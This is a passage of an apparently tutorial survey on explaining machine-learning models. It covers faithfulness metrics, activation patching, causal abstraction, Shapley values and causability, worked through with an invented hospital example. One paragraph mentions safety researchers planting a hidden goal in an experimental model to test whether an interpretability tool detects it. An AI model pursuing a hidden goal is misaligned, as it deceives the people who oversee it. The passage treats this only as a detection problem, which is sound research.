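One answer is no, because an explanation is meant for a person. Wood-Doughty and colleagues point out that a long list of numbers can describe a prediction accurately but be impossible for a human to interpret. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred explanations that listed all the evidence for and against a diagnosis. If doctors reject an accurate explanation, they may also ignore a useful prediction. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats utility (whether an explanation helps people achieve their goal) as a third quality alongside plausibility and faithfulness.

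An unconvincing explanation can reveal a fault. "Yes because it is black and white" is a poor reason to think there is a storm, but a developer who reads it could show the classifier the same picture in colour and see whether the answer changes. The more natural sentence about clouds would give the developer no reason to look for a problem. Two people rated 150 explanations from CAuSE and the imitation on whether they gave a coherent justification for the classifier's answer, even if a human would reason differently. CAuSE scored 2.49 out of 5 and the imitation 2.29. The difference is small and neither score is high, but they suggest that the less human-sounding explanations were at least as useful for this purpose.

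How useful an unconvincing explanation is depends on why it is unconvincing. If nobody can understand it, someone has to translate it first. If people understand it but find it surprising, its value depends on whether they can investigate. A doctor auditing the model could find "Asthma lowered the risk" very useful, but a doctor on a busy shift might lose confidence in the software and ignore a correct warning.

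## Causal faithfulness: do the stated reasons drive the output?

A developer can test an explanation by changing the model's inputs or internal values. The explanation is causally faithful if the results match what it implies. For the pneumonia formula, the attribution "low blood pressure +0.8" implies that entering normal blood pressure for the same patient would lower the log-odds by 0.8, and it does. This test shows how the model's prediction would change, not whether treating the patient's blood pressure would help them.

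### Three formulas for faithfulness

Let s(x) be the score that a model gives to the output under explanation, such as the probability of death for patient x. In 2019, Yeh and others proposed a metric for feature attributions called infidelity:

infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here I is a change subtracted from the input, and φ lists the attributions per unit of each feature. Multiplying each attribution by the change in its feature and adding up the results gives φ · I, the predicted drop in the score. The square brackets contain the actual drop. The metric averages the squared difference between the predicted and actual drops over many changes, so a lower value is better.

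An attribution can be exact for one score and only approximate for another that the model calculates from it. The pneumonia formula's weights have an infidelity of zero if s is the log-odds, because the contributions add up, but no list of numbers can achieve this for every change if s is the probability. For the 70-year-old with low blood pressure and asthma, normal blood pressure would reduce the risk by 6.7 percentage points, and so would being 50. Both changes together would reduce it by 10.1 points, less than the 13.4 points obtained by adding the separate reductions.

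Some explanations just cite a set of inputs, R, without giving numbers. DeYoung and others proposed two metrics for these in 2020:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

A good result is a low sufficiency score, which means the cited inputs support the output by themselves, and a high comprehensiveness score, which means the output depends on those inputs.

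Suppose a hospital alarm has two inputs, low blood pressure (A) and high fever (B). A patient has both, the alarm sounds, and the explanation cites only A. The score is 1 if the alarm sounds and 0 if it doesn't.

| Alarm rule | Score with only A kept | Score with A removed | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 1 | 0 (best) | 0 (worst) |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 (worst) | 1 (best) |

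Under the "or" rule, low blood pressure is enough to set off the alarm, but correcting it would not stop the alarm because the fever remains. Under the "and" rule, low blood pressure is not enough by itself, but correcting it would stop the alarm. "Because of low blood pressure" is a reasonable explanation in both cases if the listener knows whether it means that low blood pressure was enough to set off the alarm or that correcting it would stop the alarm.

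Infidelity does not separate the two cases. If we write the explanation as the attributions (1, 0) and remove one input at a time, its infidelity is 0.5 under both rules. Under the "or" rule, removing either input alone changes nothing, so the attributions (0, 0) would get a perfect score despite assigning no importance to either input.

### What the metrics disagree about

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, a November 2026 paper by Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, splits every metric of this kind into three parts. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which someone runs the model. The assessment rule determines what counts as a good result for each comparison, and the aggregation rule combines the results into one number. The paper rewrites eight published metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Five of them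 look like this:

| Metric | Comparisons | Good result | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Chosen changes to the input | The attributions predict the drop in score | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Larger summed attributions go with larger drops | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Cited inputs removed | The score falls | None needed |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Top-ranked features removed, a few more each time | The score falls early | Average |
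| Sufficiency | Only the cited inputs kept | The score stays high | None needed |

Small differences between these choices can matter. Doubling every number in an attribution list leaves its faithfulness correlation the same but usually changes its infidelity.

Shanklin and colleagues also construct an example in which the metrics contradict each other. A model has four features, all present, and gives a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations offer different attributions, and the metrics for cited inputs use the two highest-ranked features from each:

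| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each metric ranks a different explanation first, and infidelity and comprehensiveness rank the three in opposite orders. The first explanation gives the exact effect of removing each feature, but its top two features alone produce a score of only 1 out of 20. The model is fairly ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

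Other researchers have reacted to such disagreements by calling some faithfulness metrics too unreliable for real use. Shanklin and colleagues argue that most of the differences they found are not measurement errors. All eight metrics compare an explanation with the model's behaviour, but a list of features does not specify which behaviour it describes. Someone has to decide that from the explanation's purpose. Shanklin and colleagues use notices to refused loan applicants to show that a particular setting can determine some of these choices and leave others open.

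This argument explains the alarm example well, but the four-feature model is a constructed case, so it proves that the metrics can disagree but not how often they do. Because they can disagree, a company could pick whichever metric favours its explanations, unless it has to justify the choice before seeing the scores.

### Inputs the model has never seen

Removing an input is easy in the alarm example because the rule covers every combination of inputs. A learned model is fitted only to its training data. If a neural network takes blood pressure as a number and an analyst "removes" it by entering zero, the resulting input is unlike any patient in that data. The prediction may then change because blood pressure mattered or because the network behaves erratically on impossible values, and the metric cannot distinguish the two.

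Madsen and colleagues make this objection to the usual replacements for words in a text, such as zeros, random tokens or arbitrary blanks. One remedy is to delete the features from the training data and retrain, but this tests a new model instead of the one that made the prediction.

One remedy is to make missing inputs a normal part of training. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in text in which a special mask token had replaced some of the words. To find out how much a word mattered, a user replaces it with the mask token and measures the drop in the output's logit.

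This avoids the unfamiliar token, but it measures the effect of hiding a word, which can be smaller than the effect of changing it. In "the capital of France is Paris", a model could probably guess a hidden "capital" from the other words, so the measured effect would be close to zero even if the model relied on the word when it was visible. The "or" alarm has the same problem, because another input supplies what the test removed.

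### Five conditions for a built-in explanation

Madsen and colleagues propose five conditions that training should build into a model's explanations. The first three concern causal faithfulness:

- Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
- Agreement: the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out. If Δ is the actual change in the logit and Δ̂ the predicted change, then |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ, where ξ is a tolerance chosen in advance.
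- Validity: training prepared the model for the altered states that the test uses.

The other two concern what they call semantic faithfulness:

- Interpretation: the human description of each variable is accurate.
- Coverage: the explained part accounts for at least a chosen share of the prediction, and the developers report the rest.

In the invented example for Steerling-8B, a concept for antibiotics contributed +2.1 to the logit of 4.6 for "penicillin". The concept meets the nativeness condition because its contribution is part of the sum that produces the logit. Agreement is exact because removing the contribution lowers the logit by the same 2.1, to 2.5. The software must keep the residual at its original value during this test, because recalculating it would cancel the edit. Validity requires edits to stay within the range of concept values that occurred in training. Coverage is 91%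 if the unnamed concepts are counted.

These conditions are useful because they separate problems that a single faithfulness score would combine. A classifier that detects "past tense" in a network's activations might fail the agreement condition, because the network can contain this information without using it. Deleting words from an ordinary language model's input usually fails the validity condition. For Steerling-8B, exact agreement proves little, because the sum in the last layer would balance even if the concepts were useless. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in the interpretation condition, for which the evidence was a small study of human ratings.

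A developer can also train a model directly for agreement between its stated reasons and what drives its output. Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*, did this for a model that recognises pain and emotions from facial muscle movements, such as a lowered brow. They gave it a graph of which movements should count towards each expression. During training, they set one movement at a time to zero inside the model, and penalised the model if its prediction stayed the same when the graph marked that movement as relevant, or changed when the graph marked it as irrelevant.

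For pain, where an established formula lists the relevant movements, agreement between the formula and the movements the model used rose from 0.08 to 0.57, while the model's AUC for detecting pain fell from 0.83 to 0.79. In a separate test on emotions, training with a graph learned from data raised agreement with that graph from 0.50 to 0.84, but agreement with the movements present in the faces stayed at the control level of 0.24. Training with a graph based on an established coding scheme raised agreement with the movements present to 0.59. Huynh and colleagues note that their metric measures whether the model follows the supplied graph, so a model can become faithful to a mistaken account of emotions.

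### Activation patching

Researchers who study an existing network often intervene on its activations instead of its inputs. The standard method is activation patching, which replaces some of the activations computed for one input with those from another. The earlier experiment that swapped Texas for California inside Claude was a similar intervention.

Take a language model that adds two-digit numbers. A person who adds 38 and 25 gets 13 in the ones column and carries a 1. A researcher suspects that certain values in one layer of the network store this carry, and can test the idea as follows:

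1. Run the model on the base input, 38 + 25. It answers 63.
2. Run it on a source input with no carry, such as 21 + 14, and save the suspected values.
3. Run the base input again up to that layer, and replace the suspected values with the saved ones.
4. Let the remaining layers run normally and read the answer.

If the values store only the carry, the answer should be 53. If it is still 63, the later layers probably do not get the carry from these values. If it is 35, the researcher has copied too much and replaced the whole problem.

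Patching has an advantage over entering zeros because the inserted values come from a real input. The combination may still be new to the network, since no ordinary sum has the digits of 38 + 25 and no carry. A successful patch also shows only that changing these values is enough to change the answer. To find out whether the network depends on them, the researcher has to remove them and see whether its addition becomes less accurate.

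### What causal abstraction requires

One successful patch supports one claim about one variable. Causal abstraction extends the idea to a whole algorithm. A researcher writes down a simple procedure that the network might be following, matches each of its variables to something inside the network, and makes the same swap in both. The procedure is an abstraction of the network if

network's output after the swap = procedure's output after the swap

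for every base and source input, and for every variable the researcher swaps. In practice, researchers test a sample of inputs and report the percentage of matches, known as interchange intervention accuracy.

Swapping intermediate values is a much stricter test than comparing answers. A lookup table of all two-digit sums would give the same answers as column addition, but it has no carry to swap. Interventions can therefore distinguish two procedures that always give the same answers in normal use.

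*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) points out that matching the results of interventions does not establish where the network stores each variable. A stronger version, constructive causal abstraction, requires each variable to have its own block of the network's values, with any unused values in a leftover block.

Networks rarely store a concept in a few dedicated neurons, so researchers usually add an alignment map, φ, which converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap one of these coordinates, convert everything back with φ⁻¹, and run the rest of the network. φ is often a rotation, which lets a variable lie along any direction in the activations. A computer searches for the rotation that gives the highest intervention accuracy. Two objections from 2025 concern how much high accuracy proves.

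### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether these tests single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be computed in several ways. For example, a procedure can check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it can check for "A without B" and "B without A" separately and combine the results. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit, meaning a part of the network that connects the inputs to the output.

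They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. When they used interventions to test only two candidate procedures, they found 159 perfect ways to match them to the network, including at least one for each procedure. Most of these explanations were incompatible because they described different procedures or placed the same procedure in different neurons.

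The problem was worse in larger networks. When each hidden layer grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches under intervention rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

One reply is that these tasks are unusually easy to explain in several ways. XOR has only four input combinations, which rule out few hypotheses. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline levelled off after four gates. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. This suggests that the problem is not limited to the smallest networks, but nobody can count circuits exhaustively in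 a large language model.

The circuit test also measures only sufficiency, because it keeps a circuit and removes everything else. Like the "or" alarm, a network with spare capacity can contain many parts that are each sufficient on their own. A further test would be to remove the circuit and see what the rest of the network can do. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers justify what they leave out of an explanation.

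Another reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. An explanation of a network may be good enough if it correctly predicts the network's behaviour and lets an engineer control it. This reply is convincing for an engineer who wants to adjust an output, but less helpful for an auditor who wants to disable a dangerous behaviour, because switching off one of 85 sufficient circuits may leave others working.

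### When the mapping does the work

The other objection concerns the alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any reversible function, then every suitable procedure is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- no layer loses information about the input;
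- every layer has some setting that would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to match the steps of the procedure;
- the network solves the task.

The proof relies on each input producing different activations. An unrestricted map can use these activations to identify the base and source inputs, compute the answer the procedure would give after the swap, and choose new activations that make the network output that answer. The map itself carries out the procedure, so the network only has to produce the output.

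They also tried this on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". With a flexible neural network as the map, intervention accuracy reached 100% even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the proof to the "triviality" arguments of the philosophers Putnam and Searle, who held that under loose enough rules almost any physical object could count as running any program. The proof shows that causal requirements do not prevent this if the mapping is unrestricted, though many expected they would.

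One response is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations, although a map that is too simple may miss a real variable. With rotations, intervention accuracy rose during training roughly in line with the model's real ability, as one would expect if the test measured something about the model. But Sutter and colleagues could not give a formal reason to prefer rotations, and growing evidence suggests that networks store some information in more complicated ways.

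Testing on new cases is a better safeguard. The proof guarantees that a perfect map exists, but a computer may not be able to learn it from limited data. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, the flexible map failed, apparently because it had learned facts about particular names instead of how the model kept track of people. A network with random weights also provides a useful baseline, as it does for heat maps and sparse autoencoders.

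### Simple maps can also mislead

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) shows that restricting the map to linear functions, which include rotations, isn't enough either. The paper tested a rule that no competent model of English should follow: use "is" after a man and "are" after a woman. One direction in the model's activations separated male from female subjects, and another controlled whether the next verb was singular or plural. A linear map joined the two, so swapping in activations from a sentence about a woman made plural verbs more likely, as if the model followed the rule.

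The researchers call such a combination a parasite feature. Suppose someone adds a neuron to a network that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. A map can still define a new coordinate halfway between this neuron and the direction for verb number. Swapping that coordinate changes both the neuron and the verb number, so the neuron appears to control the verb.

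They found the same pattern for the carry in two-digit addition, where they tested a hypothesis that a published benchmark had treated as plausible. They could control the carry in the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with a map slightly more flexible than a rotation. But removing the two directions that the map had found lowered accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.1%. The two directions may play a small part, but the model doesn't depend on them to carry. This evidence isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

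Researchers disagree about whether such cases are errors. Makelov and others warned in 2024 that patches can work by activating pathways that are dormant in normal use. Wu and others replied that using these pathways does not automatically make an explanation unfaithful. Part of the disagreement is about purpose. A parasite feature can be used to control the model's output, but it explains an ordinary answer poorly because the model did not use that pathway to produce it.

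Comparing with normal activations can help tell the difference. For real subject-verb agreement, the activations for sentences with singular subjects already lay in the region where the model produced singular verbs, and those for plural subjects lay in the plural region. For the parasite features, the map separated the activations for the two groups of inputs, but both groups lay where swapping made no difference to the output. Only the intervention pushed them into regions that changed the output.

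### Testing an explanation written in English

The same questions arise for Anthropic's tool that describes activations in English. Šekrst and Geld argued in October 2026 that a description can score well in training if it identifies an activation, even if it misstates what the activation does.

Anthropic's researchers tested some descriptions by intervention. When Claude was about to write the second line of a couplet, the tool's description indicated that Claude planned to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and used the difference between the two activations to alter Claude's own. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. In another experiment, they changed "even numbers are rewarded" to "even numbers are penalized" in a description, and Claude's answers changed.

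Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments connect the activations to the output, but they object to the conclusion that the second one revealed a belief. The edit could have had the same effect on a stored copy of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. The objection seems stronger against "belief" than against the rhyme, where the description contained a specific prediction about a word Claude had not yet written.

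Causal faithfulness matters most when safety researchers want to detect behaviour such as a hidden goal. They can plant a goal in an experimental model and check whether the tool finds it, but nobody has a record of the true goals of a model in actual use. Šekrst and Geld therefore recommend testing a sample of the explanatory statements by intervention, reporting them separately from the identifying ones, and requiring more evidence when a mistake would do serious harm.

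They also suggest a first test that takes little effort, in which a researcher edits one statement and rebuilds the activation. If the activation does not change, the tool's score does not support that statement. If it does change, the researcher can apply the difference to the model and see whether its behaviour changes as the statement implies. Even if the behaviour changes as expected, the effect could come through a route the model does not normally use, as with the parasite features, so the researcher would also need to remove the original activation pattern and check that the behaviour weakens.

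## Causal understanding of the world behind the data

Changing a model's inputs or internal values shows how its output would change. Doctors usually also want to know what would happen to the patient, and a perfectly faithful explanation of the model can mislead them about this. For example, the attribution "asthma −0.5" describes the pneumonia formula exactly, but the formula's arithmetic cannot establish that asthma helps people survive pneumonia, which is a claim about patients and their hospital care.

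### Observing and intervening

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation for this difference. P(death | asthma) is the death rate among patients the hospital observes to have asthma. P(death | do(asthma)) is the death rate that would follow if someone intervened to give every patient asthma. The two rates can differ because people with asthma may differ from other patients in ways that asthma did not cause.

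*Causality Learning* (Xu, Duong et al., 2020) gives the example of a drug that doctors prescribe mostly to older patients, who also recover less often. A simple comparison of people who took the drug with people who did not would make the drug look worse than it is. Age is a confounder here, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. A mediator is a step between a cause and its effect, as blood sugar would be if the drug works by lowering it. To measure the drug's whole effect, researchers should compare patients of the same age. But they should not compare only patients who ended up with the same blood sugar, because that would hide the benefit.

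### The asthma pattern in numbers

The following numbers are invented and separate from the earlier table of 1,000 patients.

| | Given intensive care | Deaths with intensive care | Deaths without it | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with asthma | 90% | 10% | 30% | 12% |
| Other patients | 20% | 8% | 20% | 17.6% |

The overall rates are weighted averages. For patients with asthma, the rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%, and for the others it is 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 20% = 17.6%. Asthma looks protective overall, yet patients with asthma die more often at each level of care. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

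If patients with asthma received intensive care only as often as the others, 26% of them would die (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30%). Asthma therefore adds 8.4 percentage points to mortality when care is equally common in both groups (26% against 17.6%), and the extra care removes 14 points (from 26% to 12%), which leaves a difference of −5.6 points between the two groups.

Intensive care is a mediator in this example, because asthma leads doctors to provide it and it prevents deaths. It is not a confounder, since it does not cause asthma. If nothing else affects both asthma and survival, asthma lowers the death rate in this hospital by 5.6 points, but only while the hospital keeps treating these patients intensively.

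The 26% also depends on the assumption that doctors do not pick the sicker patients within each group for intensive care. If they do, the patients who lost their place would be sicker than those who now go without, and the true figure would probably be higher.

Now suppose that the columns of the table describe age, with "under 60" in place of "given intensive care". Every number stays the same, but age cannot be a consequence of asthma. If younger patients are more likely to have asthma, age is a confounder, and the effect of asthma comes from averaging over the ages of all patients:

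P(death | do(asthma)) = sum over age groups of P(death | asthma, age group) × P(age group)

If 8% of all patients have asthma, 25.6% of all patients are under 60. The death rate would then be 24.9% if everyone had asthma and 16.9% if nobody did, so asthma raises it by 8 points. The same table therefore supports an effect of −5.6 or +8 points, depending on what causes what.

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) construct four causal structures that all produce the same pattern of inputs. For example, obesity and sleep apnea could each make the other worse, or a genetic predisposition could cause both. We could not determine which structure is right by collecting more records of the same kind.

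### Shapley values and the inputs left out

A similar ambiguity lies behind a long dispute over Shapley values, the feature attributions that SHAP produces. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. For a model, the inputs are the players and the prediction is the payout. An analyst reveals the inputs one at a time, notes how much each one changes the expected prediction, and averages over every possible order:

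φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of input i, S is the set of inputs already revealed, and v(S) is the prediction expected when only those inputs are known. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, explain that this is the only way of dividing the payout that has four properties:

- The values add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.
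- Two inputs that always contribute equally receive equal values.
- An input that never changes v receives zero.
- If two games are added together, so are their values.

These properties do not settle how to calculate v. A model needs a value for every input, so the analyst has to fill in those that have not been revealed. There are two common ways:

- The conditional version fills them in from patients who match the known inputs: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].
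- The interventional version, also called marginal, fills them in from all patients, whatever the known inputs are: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

Suppose a model outputs −0.5 for patients with asthma and 0 for everyone else. The data also include inhaler use, which the model ignores. Half of the patients have asthma and use an inhaler, and the other half don't have asthma and don't use one, so the average output is −0.25. The output for a patient with asthma differs from this average by −0.25, which is the amount to divide.

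If the analyst reveals asthma first, asthma receives the whole −0.25 in both versions. If the analyst reveals the inhaler first, the conditional version averages only over patients with asthma, so the inhaler receives −0.25. The interventional version keeps the original mix of patients with and without asthma, so the inhaler receives 0 and asthma receives −0.25. Averaging the two orders gives conditional values of −0.125 each and interventional values of −0.25 for asthma and 0 for the inhaler.

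Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an example of this form to argue for the interventional version. They distinguish a patient's real features from the numbers someone enters into the software. Entering a different number does not change the patient's other features, so the remaining inputs should keep their usual distribution. SHAP's designers had defined v conditionally and used the interventional calculation as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the interventional calculation is the correct one, and wanted to stop others from bringing it closer to the conditional definition. They say their argument covers only what causes the software's output, not causes in the outside world.

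Aas and colleagues had taken the opposite view earlier that year. Inputs are rarely independent in real data, and Aas and colleagues argue that treating them as independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. For instance, the interventional version can involve running the model on a child under 16 with a driving licence. Some tests of faithfulness have the same problem of giving the model unfamiliar inputs.

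Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) show in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that interventional Shapley values can hide discrimination. They trained a neural network to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further to suppress its dependence on the input for sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data, presumably because other inputs reveal a person's sex. The interventional value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional values were similar for both networks.

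Another test used artificial data in which five known features made each outlier unusual. Between a quarter and two-thirds of the interventional explanations failed to rank those five features highest, depending on the noise in the data. The conditional explanations failed far less often.

#### Which question each version answers

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model on loan records and replaced each applicant's features with average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking, as expected, because that ranking gives no credit to inputs the model ignores. The ranking is useful to someone who wants a different output from the model, but the experiment did not test whether the changes would make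 anyone more likely to repay a loan.

In their second experiment, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model they trained tended to pick one gene from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional values identified more of the 40, because these values spread credit to correlated genes that the model had left out. Interventional values worked about as well with a different type of model, which spread credit across correlated genes itself and took seconds to fit, compared with six hours for the conditional calculation. Either ranking could help a biologist choose which genes to test in the laboratory. But the researchers knew that genes caused the response only because they had built the simulation that way.

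Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, rejects this compromise and calls the conditional version fundamentally unsound. With two inputs, its values average the results under two opposite causal assumptions, which in the inhaler example are that asthma causes inhaler use and that inhaler use causes asthma. This is a good reason not to read conditional values as effects, but a weaker objection to using them as a measure of information, because knowing that someone uses an inhaler does help predict the model's output.

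Recent work mostly asks researchers to name the version they use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends this and notes that the two versions agree in general only when the inputs are independent. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that current releases of widely used software default to the interventional version, but considers the conditional version the relevant one for finding out which inputs carry information. Other work tries to combine the advantages of both. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), co-written by two of the three researchers who made the original case for interventional values, limits the calculation to realistic inputs.

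Neither version accounts for how real features affect each other. Heskes and colleagues describe a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone. The interventional version gives identical explanations for an autumn day and a winter day that are both 13°C, although 13°C is unusually warm for winter. Their causal Shapley values fill in the missing inputs according to what would happen if someone changed the real feature. Since the season affects the temperature, it receives part of the credit. If the hospital's model used only intensive care as an input, asthma would similarly receive credit for leading to that care.

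To calculate causal Shapley values, the analyst has to supply a causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which others. If the graph is wrong, the explanation will be wrong too. Even with the right graph, the values explain the model's prediction, which may still be a poor guide to what would happen to the patient.

The choice may matter less to users than this dispute suggests. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. No version reliably made their decisions more accurate. Worryingly, conditional values still raised the odds of reporting greater confidence by 58% relative to no explanation.

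### Causability and how to measure it

A person can also draw the wrong causal conclusion from a correct explanation. This is why Holzinger and colleagues treat causability as a property of a person and explainability as a property of a system. By their definition, an explanation has high causability if it gives a human expert the required understanding of the causes effectively, efficiently and to the expert's satisfaction in a particular setting. The same list of attributions could therefore have high causability for a lung specialist who knows how the hospital treats asthma, and low causability for a new data analyst. Holzinger and colleagues add that measuring the causability of a machine's explanation requires either a causal model, which most machine-learning methods lack, or a way to translate the machine's model into one.

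In *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine*, Holzinger (2021) wants experts to be able to ask a system "what if" questions, such as what it would conclude if the cells in an image were slightly bigger. The answer would help a pathologist understand how the system's prediction depends on cell size, but it would not show whether the disease itself would be different.

To measure causability, Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, adapted a popular questionnaire about software usability. Their System Causability Scale has ten statements, including:

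- "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality."
- "I could change the level of detail on demand."
- "I did not find inconsistencies between explanations."

The user rates each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The score is the total divided by 50, so it ranges from 0.2 to 1.

The paper's only evidence is an illustration in which one doctor from the Ottawa Hospital rated the Framingham Risk Tool, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of heart disease. The doctor gave it 43 points out of 50, a score of 0.86. This shows that a doctor can fill in the questionnaire, but not whether different doctors would agree or whether a high score means that someone understands the causes correctly.

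The second problem seems more serious, because people rate their own understanding on the scale and nothing checks whether they are right. A doctor who wrongly concluded that patients with asthma need less care could strongly agree that the explanation helped them understand causality. A test of causability could instead have the doctor predict what would happen if the hospital gave these patients less intensive care, and compare the prediction with known results. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, a survey, also expresses doubt that measuring causability is enough to improve medical decisions. It notes that an intervention can change the distribution of the inputs, which may make the model itself unreliable.

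*Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) found that explanations can create false causal beliefs. In the first experiment, 93 people considered how a friend called Tom could increase his salary. Some learned only that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000. Others also read counterfactual explanations, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had rented a penthouse apartment. Participants then rated how strongly they would recommend each change as a way to earn more.

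People who read the explanations gave significantly higher ratings, even though expensive flats and haircuts are more likely to be results of a high salary than causes. Their ratings of how well these things predict salary were not significantly higher than those of people who saw only the prediction, so the explanations seem to have changed their beliefs about causes in particular. A second experiment with 271 people had the same result. It also tested a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, which lowered the ratings to about those of people who saw no explanations. The experiments measured advice about a fictional friend, and doctors might be more careful. Still, a hospital could easily put a short warning next to its risk scores.

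### Do interpretable models help find causes?

The hope that a readable model will reveal causes has some mathematical basis. A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes as an analyst varies one input and leaves the others as they are in the data:

average prediction at x = E[f(x, X_others)]

Xu and colleagues describe work that uses these plots to extract causal information. The calculation has the same form as the formula for do(asthma), with the model's predictions in place of the true death rates, so under the right conditions the plot does show a real effect. For the total effect of asthma on deaths, the main conditions are:

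- The other inputs account for all the common causes of asthma and death.
- They do not include consequences of asthma, such as intensive care.
- The data contain enough patients with and without asthma at each combination of the other inputs.
- The model's predictions are accurate for those combinations.

The invented table shows what happens when an analyst gets the first two wrong. Suppose one accurate model uses asthma and the table's second column, and another uses only asthma.

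| What the second column records | Model with both inputs: asthma adds 8 points | Model with asthma alone: asthma removes 5.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Age under 60 (a confounder) | The true effect of asthma | Wrong, because it mixes in the effect of age |
| Intensive care (a mediator) | The effect if care no longer depended on asthma | The total effect under existing care |

Both numbers are perfectly faithful to their models, whichever variable the column records. Deciding which one describes the effect of asthma requires knowing how the hospital works.

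A model does not have to be interpretable to meet these conditions. A neural network that met them would give the same answer as a readable formula that did, and leaving out an important common cause would make either equally misleading. A readable model does make it easier to see which inputs the developers included and to notice a pattern that needs explaining. In the pneumonia study, the doctors identified the probable cause of a pattern found in the model. Without causal assumptions, a model can still forecast deaths under existing care and suggest hypotheses, as Lipton pointed out, but someone then has to test those hypotheses.

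If the hospital has one free place in intensive care, it needs to know how much that place would help each patient. Even a correct estimate of the effect of asthma may not show this. In Xu and colleagues' notation, each patient has two potential outcomes, Y₁ with the treatment and Y₀ without it, and the hospital can observe only one of them. If Y is 1 for a death and 0 for survival, the average benefit for patients with asthma is the average of Y₀ − Y₁ in that group.

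If doctors do not select patients for intensive care by severity, the table gives this benefit directly. Intensive care lowers the death rate by 20 points for patients with asthma (from 30% to 10%) and by 12 points for the others (from 20% to 8%), so the place should go to the patient with asthma. But a model that accurately predicts death using only whether a patient has asthma gives that patient a risk of 12% and the other patient 17.6%. A hospital that ranked patients by predicted risk would therefore choose the wrong one. If doctors do select by severity, the hospital would have to measure severity and adjust for it, or assign some places at random in a trial, to estimate the benefit.

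## Where the criteria conflict

Meeting one criterion can make another harder or impossible to meet. Some of these conflicts are mathematically proven, while others have only appeared in experiments or in practice. A proven conflict applies to every model and method that satisfies the proof's assumptions, so a developer can avoid it only by dropping an assumption. An observed conflict may disappear if someone finds a better method.

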